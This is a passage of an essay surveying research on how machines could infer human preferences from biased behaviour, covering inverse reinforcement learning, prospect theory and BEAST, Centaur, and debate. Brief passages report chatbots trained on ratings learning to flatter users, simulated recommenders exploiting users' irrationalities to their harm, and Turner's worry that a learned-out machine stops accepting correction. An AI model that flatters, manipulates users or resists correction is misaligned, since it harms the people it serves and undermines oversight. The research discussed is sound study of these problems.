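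Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 27 (54 per cent) also thought she preferred the cafe. This hardly shows that people can reliably infer her preference despite the donuts, but it does suggest that many of them don't just count choices. Other subjects, who saw a single trip and had to explain it in their own words, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences than temptation. One such explanation is that she didn't know a nearer donut shop was open. Evans and colleagues' program also ranked these explanations above temptation. Evans and colleagues used human judgment as their standard of success, but called for a better one.

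Their program could only find the biases that they had put into it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, asked whether a machine could learn the biases as well. They simulated twelve kinds of demonstrator moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, some of them short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and trained a neural network to imitate how each one planned. They then measured how much of the available reward a machine could collect if it acted on the reward function it had inferred:

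| How the machine modelled the demonstrator | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned the planner, starting from near-perfect rationality | 86% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned the planner with neither kind of help | 3% |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. The machine in that row predicted behaviour better than the others. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, it predicted 72 per cent of moves in rearranged grids, compared with 64 per cent for the machine that started from near-perfect rationality. Yet it learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. Its score was the same for every demonstrator, which suggests that it had found something close to the planner that ignores its reward function. A machine can therefore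 imitate people very well without learning their preferences.

Using neural networks to learn the biases also lost some reward, because the networks only approximated the planning calculations. With a perfectly rational demonstrator, a machine using exact calculations collected 98 per cent of the reward, while the networks collected about 87 per cent. That loss roughly cancelled the gain from learning the biases. Shah and colleagues concluded that machines would need something between learning everything from data and relying on known human biases. Neural networks have improved so much since 2019 that the 11-point loss is a poor guide to what is possible now, but even a better network would need an assumption about how people plan.

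### How good the model has to be

Russell treats irrationality as an obstacle to inferring people's preferences, but it can also make them easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases and examined how much a machine could learn from each person's behaviour if it knew exactly which bias they had. In small random environments, every bias they tested could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did, except one based on prospect theory's account of how people perceive gains and losses.

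In one driving simulation, a short-sighted driver's behaviour revealed more about her preferences than a far-sighted driver's. The far-sighted driver merged between two cars in much the same way whether or not she cared about speed, so a machine could learn almost nothing about her preferences from her behaviour. The short-sighted driver went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and merged if she cared less. With four possible reward functions, the far-sighted driver's behaviour removed only 0.3 per cent of the machine's uncertainty, while the short-sighted driver's removed half, about as much as the answer to one well-chosen yes-or-no question.

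This advantage depends on knowing the bias. When Chan and colleagues had the machine treat biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one farther away, and the machine infers that she values the small one nearly as much. But if the machine correctly modelled someone as short-sighted and only got the degree wrong, it usually still did better than if it had assumed noisy rationality.

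All of these people were simulated, because testing the method on real people would require knowing their true reward functions. Researchers would have to infer those from what people do or say, and if they were wrong about people's biases, they could infer the wrong reward functions and never find out.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a slightly wrong model of people can, in the worst case, lead to a very wrong conclusion about what they want. When actions vary continuously, as with how hard to press a pedal, the paper proves that however close the model is to the real person, there is some possible person it would fit that closely whose preferences the machine would badly misjudge. But the proof constructs this person by changing the probability of exactly the actions that the machine observes, and real people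 are unlikely to differ from the model in exactly that way.

They also prove a more hopeful result. Suppose that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less inclined to choose it, so that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. A precise version of this condition gives

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the model of the person

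where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. The model also needs to be accurate only in situations that the person actually gets into. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, so it isn't a law of human behaviour.

Hong and colleagues checked the result with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. A machine built to assume near-perfect play therefore inferred the landing pad's position inaccurately. The estimate steadily improved as the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the machine's model.

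This is encouraging for Russell, because it suggests that psychologists' work can be useful before they have a perfect theory of the mind. However, the machine had to learn only one number, the position of the pad, and everyone knew that the players wanted to land on it. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would identify a single reward function, which sets aside Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Their guarantee wouldn't have helped with Harriet's staples either. Even with a perfect model of how she makes mistakes, the robot would have failed because it had ruled out the true value of a paperclip.

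Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's research centre, worries more generally about errors like these. In a review of the book on his website, TurnTrout, he argues that Russell's approach requires researchers to get "component after component" right enough. The machine needs a good model of human mistakes, and it must work out what people believe and correctly identify the person whose preferences it is learning. He also doubts that uncertainty will keep the machine deferential. Once it has learned everything it can from a person's behaviour, it has no further reason to let her correct it, even if an error in one of the components has led it to the wrong preferences.

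Turner suggests that a machine might be more robust if it predicted how highly a person would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and then took the action with the highest predicted rating. He expects errors in these predictions to be less likely to turn the machine against the person's interests. He may be right, but the proposal doesn't avoid the problem of irrationality. Nobody observes the ratings people would give after long thought, so the machine needs some theory of which mistakes that thought would correct.

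### What else a machine could do with the model

A good model of human mistakes is also useful to someone who wants to exploit them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) simulates a system that recommends one video a day to each of 150 users and tries to get them to watch it to the end. Some features of a video, such as its genre and story, match users' preferences to varying degrees. Others, such as cliffhangers, keep users watching without giving them anything they value. Users score 0 for doing something else, and less than 0 for watching a video that is worse than the alternative.

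A system that had information about both the users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish 77 per cent of videos and left them with an average score of about −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would like most got them to finish 46 per cent and left them with an average score of about +3. Among the systems designed to get people to watch, the one that started with information only about people's irrationalities harmed them more at first than the one that started with information only about their preferences. The difference shrank as each system inferred the missing information from what people watched.

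Gorman and Armstrong built much of this result into the simulation by deciding that exploiting an irrationality would give users no benefit. Every system that tried to maximise viewing also left users worse off, including the one that began with no knowledge of them. The main problem was the systems' objective. Russell could reply that his machines' only objective would be to satisfy human preferences.

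But a machine cannot pursue those preferences properly until it has learned them, and Gorman and Armstrong worry about what it might do in the meantime. They recommend that machines learn human values directly, rather than learning people's biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This would be safer if it were possible, but Armstrong's own theorem makes it hard to see how a machine could learn values from behaviour without some account of people's mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong suggest giving the machine normative assumptions a few at a time and correcting it as it learns. Russell's programme needs research on how people go wrong, and a company that wants to keep people watching videos could use the same findings.

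## What work with psychologists and economists has produced

Russell had already worked with researchers in the human sciences when he called for their help. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) showed how psychological theory could help a neural network predict people's choices between gambles. It appeared in May 2019, a few months before *Human Compatible*, and its five authors included Russell and Thomas Griffiths, a Princeton psychologist and computer scientist.

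### A head start from psychology

Most people would rather have nothing for certain than a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100, although the two are worth the same on average. Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained choices like this with prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently and distort probabilities. The value of a gamble is then

V = Σ π(p) × v(x)

where x is each possible gain or loss, v is how good or bad it seems, p is its probability and π is the weight the person gives that probability. Suppose Harriet can take a bet that wins $150 or loses $100 with equal probability. On average she would gain $25. But if losses count double for her and she takes the probabilities at face value, the bet is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, and she turns it down.

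Bourgin and colleagues used a newer psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which starts from the average payoff of each gamble and adjusts for four tendencies. People may expect the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, care mainly about whether they win or lose, or avoid the gamble they are more likely to regret immediately.

A 2015 competition to predict such choices had supplied data on only 90 pairs of gambles, too few to train a neural network from scratch. Bourgin and colleagues therefore ran BEAST on about 100,000 invented pairs and trained a network to reproduce its predictions. They then trained the network a little more on the real choices, to correct for cases where people behaved differently from BEAST. The table shows the results on the competition's test problems. The last column is the square root of the error, which is roughly how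 far each method's predictions were from the actual percentage of people choosing a gamble.

| Method | Mean squared error × 100 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network on raw data | 7.39 | 27 points |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 | 10 points |
| Best earlier mix of BEAST and machine learning | 0.70 | 8 points |
| Neural network trained on BEAST first | 0.53 | 7 points |

The team also collected a much larger dataset by paying people online to choose between gambles, which gave them 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. The benefit of starting from BEAST, a psychological model, almost disappeared as the network got more training data. With only 90 problems to learn from, the network that had started from BEAST had an error of 0.016, against 0.039 for one that had started from nothing. With a quarter of the training data, the gap was 0.0009. With all of the training data, about ten thousand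 problems, the errors were 0.00945 and 0.00947.

As in Shah and colleagues' simulations, good predictions aren't enough to determine what people want. The network makes the same prediction whether Harriet turns down the $150 bet because losing $100 would really hurt her that much or because she overestimates how bad she would feel. In the first case, a robot shouldn't place the bet for her. In the second, a robot that took many such bets on her behalf would probably leave her better off by her own standards.

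### Whether the theory survives more data

Russell's team had also won a second competition, in 2018, with a program that gave a machine-learning algorithm both BEAST's predictions and the psychological ideas behind them. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), who include the organisers and the winners, score each entry by how many people you would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7. The only one of the 20 entries that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th.

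The runner-up, a purely psychological model based on BEAST, scored 22.7, which was not significantly worse than the winner, so the result was not a clear win for collaboration. Psychology contributed much more than machine learning to performance in this contest.

Prospect theory did surprisingly badly when Plonsky and colleagues compared it with BEAST on the kind of choices it was designed for, where people know the odds and get no feedback. The best version of prospect theory scored 7.2, and BEAST scored 15.2. BEAST grew out of research on how people learn from the results of their choices, and it does not assume that they understand and believe the odds they are given. An AI developer who chose the most famous theory in behavioural economics would have chosen the wrong one, at least for this task.

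In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) analysed people's choices in 9,831 of the online problems to find out what the older theories were missing. They used neural networks to find the best possible version of each theory, and compared these versions with a network that could use any rule. The best version of prospect theory predicted which gamble most people would favour in 82.3 per cent of problems, and the unconstrained network did so in 84.8 per cent. With only as much data as earlier experiments had collected, the networks tended to do worse than theories devised by people.

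The unconstrained network gained most of its advantage by letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer. Peterson and colleagues then used psychological theory to simplify what the network had learned, building a simpler model that also does this. The model has two ways of valuing money, one of which gives extra weight to losses, and two ways of weighing probabilities, one of which exaggerates small ones. How much it uses each one depends on both gambles. This model reached 84.2 per cent and needed less data than the unconstrained network.

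The finding makes it harder for a machine to learn what Harriet likes. If a gamble's value to her changes with whatever is offered alongside it, the machine can't learn that value from one choice and rely on it in the next. The cafeteria problem of cake and fruit poses a similar difficulty.

Six years after the first version of their paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, reported that combining BEAST with machine learning predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data. The combination also predicted well in new kinds of experiment. The advantage of using theory therefore does not always vanish, as it did in 2019. This is probably because Bourgin and colleagues used the theory only as a starting point, whose influence enough training can erase, while the newer program can use BEAST's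 prediction every time.

### Centaur

All of this concerns gambles, which are a small part of life. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to predict behaviour in any psychology experiment that can be described in words. They trained an existing language model further on 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did, and it still worked when the researchers changed an experiment's cover story or structure.

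Critics accept most of Centaur's performance figures. *Centaur: A model without a theory* reports that it outperformed existing models in 159 of 160 experiments, but objects that successful prediction is not explanation and that Centaur lacks basic human limitations. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were quite unlike people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

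Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur understood the experiments. In one experiment, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens by pressing one key to accept a tree and another, J, to reject it. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time. Centaur did not follow the order and kept predicting the real participants' choices. On all four tasks they tried, it still beat the psychologists' models, though it did worse than with the proper instructions. They conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers.

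The false instruction to press J every time is a less damaging test than it seems, because a good predictor would also have ignored it. Centaur's input still included each participant's earlier choices, which showed that the participant was not pressing J every time. Liu and Ding's other result is harder to dismiss. When they deleted everything except the sequence of keys, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four tasks, so some of its success evidently came from something other than an understanding of gardens and trees.

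The dispute about explanation matters for Russell because he needs to know which choices were mistakes. Centaur may help with this indirectly. Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They used a language model to generate the hypothesis that people count the good ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, where people followed a more reliable expert over the majority. The researchers then combined the two strategies into a simple rule that fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. Unlike Centaur, the rule describes a way of choosing, so someone could assess whether it serves shoppers well.

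### Other jobs for behavioural scientists

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) want cognitive scientists to supply the forward and inverse models that Russell's machines would need. A forward model predicts what a person will do, given her goals and beliefs. An inverse model infers her goals and beliefs from what she does, as in inverse reinforcement learning. They say that engineers often ask them for the latest model of human behaviour in a convenient format, and that no such model exists.

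Ho and Griffiths argue that engineers need a model of people that is both accurate and usable in new situations. The assumption that people are rational applies everywhere but is false. Lists of biases are more accurate, but an engineer can't use them to tell which bias will matter in a new setting, and there are many to choose from. *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) puts the number of known biases at about 200. Ho and Griffiths hope to do better with resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and computing power. If this is right, an engineer could work out where people will go wrong from the time and computing power that thinking takes, without looking up each mistake.

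This is close to Russell's own view of bounded rationality. He wants psychology mostly to help the machine understand Harriet. They share that reason, but they also want Harriet to understand the machine, so it should anticipate how people will interpret its actions. For example, a robot reaching for a cup should move in a way that lets the person beside it see which cup it is after.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, gave social scientists a different task in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They expected developers to train AI by asking people questions about what they want, and worried that people would often answer badly. One remedy they considered was debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges who is right. Nobody knew whether human judges would reliably favour the truth. Irving and Askell pointed out that researchers could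 start testing this without waiting for better AI, by having people play the debaters too.

Irving and Askell therefore need less from psychology than Russell, whose machine needs a theory of how people make mistakes. They need to know only whether a procedure leads judges to good answers, much as a court can test its rules of evidence without a theory of the brain. This approach is limited because researchers can score judges only on questions whose answers they already know, and questions about what someone should want from life rarely have known answers.

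Institutions have taken up both ideas to some extent. Griffiths was a founding investigator of Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. The Future of Life Institute, the Open Philanthropy Foundation, the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation funded the gambling research. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, covers cognitive science and economics. Irving became that institute's chief scientist.

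### What chatbots assume about people

Irving and Askell's worry soon became practical, because developers now train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a persuasive answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. A developer who treats every rating as a true preference will therefore teach the chatbot to flatter. Russell's problem applies here too, because rating an answer is a form of behaviour.

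Language models also seem to have learned to overestimate how rationally people choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked several models to predict the choices in Bourgin and colleagues' dataset. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that pays most on average, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Part of this gap arises because GPT-4o gave a single yes-or-no prediction for each problem, while the human figures are percentages, but the pattern was similar when the models predicted percentages. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions were closer to what people chose.

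Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer which objects a person likes from that person's choice among several sets of objects. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. But people also interpret each other's choices as if everyone were rational, so a human who checked the model's inferences would probably make the same mistake and approve them. This shared mistake is a problem for anyone who uses human judgment to decide whether a machine has understood someone, as Evans and colleagues did with their donut shop.

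Economists have found something similar with a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so you should pick 33. If they have all worked this out, you should pick 22, and so on down to 0. Real people stop early. In the first experiments, nobody chose 0 and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five language models from 2024 play 16 versions of the game, and all except Llama usually chose lower numbers than people had. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as playing "too smart" and often losing as a result.

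This is weaker evidence than the gambling study. The researchers told each model that it had the same skills and education as its opponents, so a low number could mean that the model was bad at playing the role of a first-year student, not that it overestimated its opponents. Still, newer models also struggle with the game. *BehaviorBench* (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the best won only 17 per cent of sessions. The best accuracy was 32.4 per cent at predicting a person's answers from demographic details, and 49 per cent at filling in an answer missing from a person's record. People's answers are partly unpredictable, so nobody should expect 100 per cent, but a machine meant to serve Harriet in particular will need to know more about her than this.

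### Whether machines still need the theory

A sceptic could accept that all these failures are real and still doubt that psychologists are the people to fix them. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and may learn how people behave from more of it. Bourgin and colleagues' results give this view some support, since their theory stopped helping once the network was trained on enough data.

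Some direct evidence supports this view. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) reports that language models show the patterns prospect theory describes, and more strongly in some settings than others, which suggests that they picked up these patterns from language and did not just memorise the famous experiments. Bini, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran many classic experiments on models of different sizes. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often more rational ones in tasks about beliefs. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025), language models did some of the theorist's work by generating practice problems resembling those people meet in life. A program that had learned from these problems predicted choices in 15 experiments better than established psychological models did. But the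 idea behind this method, that people reason well about the problems they usually face, came from psychology.

Other studies find that the resemblance is shallow. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, every model chose the expensive product more often when the purchase was a treat than when it was routine. According to the theory they were testing, people do this because a treat makes them care more about quality and less about price. The models showed both changes in only 26 per cent of cases, and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably make them more human-like. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that when choices involved risk, models designed to reason chose less like people than ordinary conversational models did.

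These results don't refute the sceptic, because they concern how models choose for themselves. A model can predict Harriet's weakness for donuts without sharing it. Liu and colleagues asked models about other people, so their study is more relevant, but it used models from 2024, and training may reduce the errors it found. For example, developers could train new models on the 13,006 gambling problems.

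People also write about things that a record of their choices doesn't show, such as what they regret, which temptations they wish they had resisted and when they think a friend is making a mistake. A model trained on this writing has some evidence about which choices people would disown, so it may already have learned many of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say behaviour can't supply. It will also have learned people's mistaken beliefs about themselves and each other, and experiments like the ones on gambling are needed to identify them.

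Researchers have the least data on the choices that matter most to Russell. They can pay thousands of people to choose between gambles, but nobody chooses thousands of times between becoming a librarian and a coal miner, and few people ever learn how the other life would have gone. If theory helps most where data are scarce, machines would need it most for choices like these. However, BEAST covers gambles with stated payoffs, and psychologists have no comparable theory of how people choose between whole lives.
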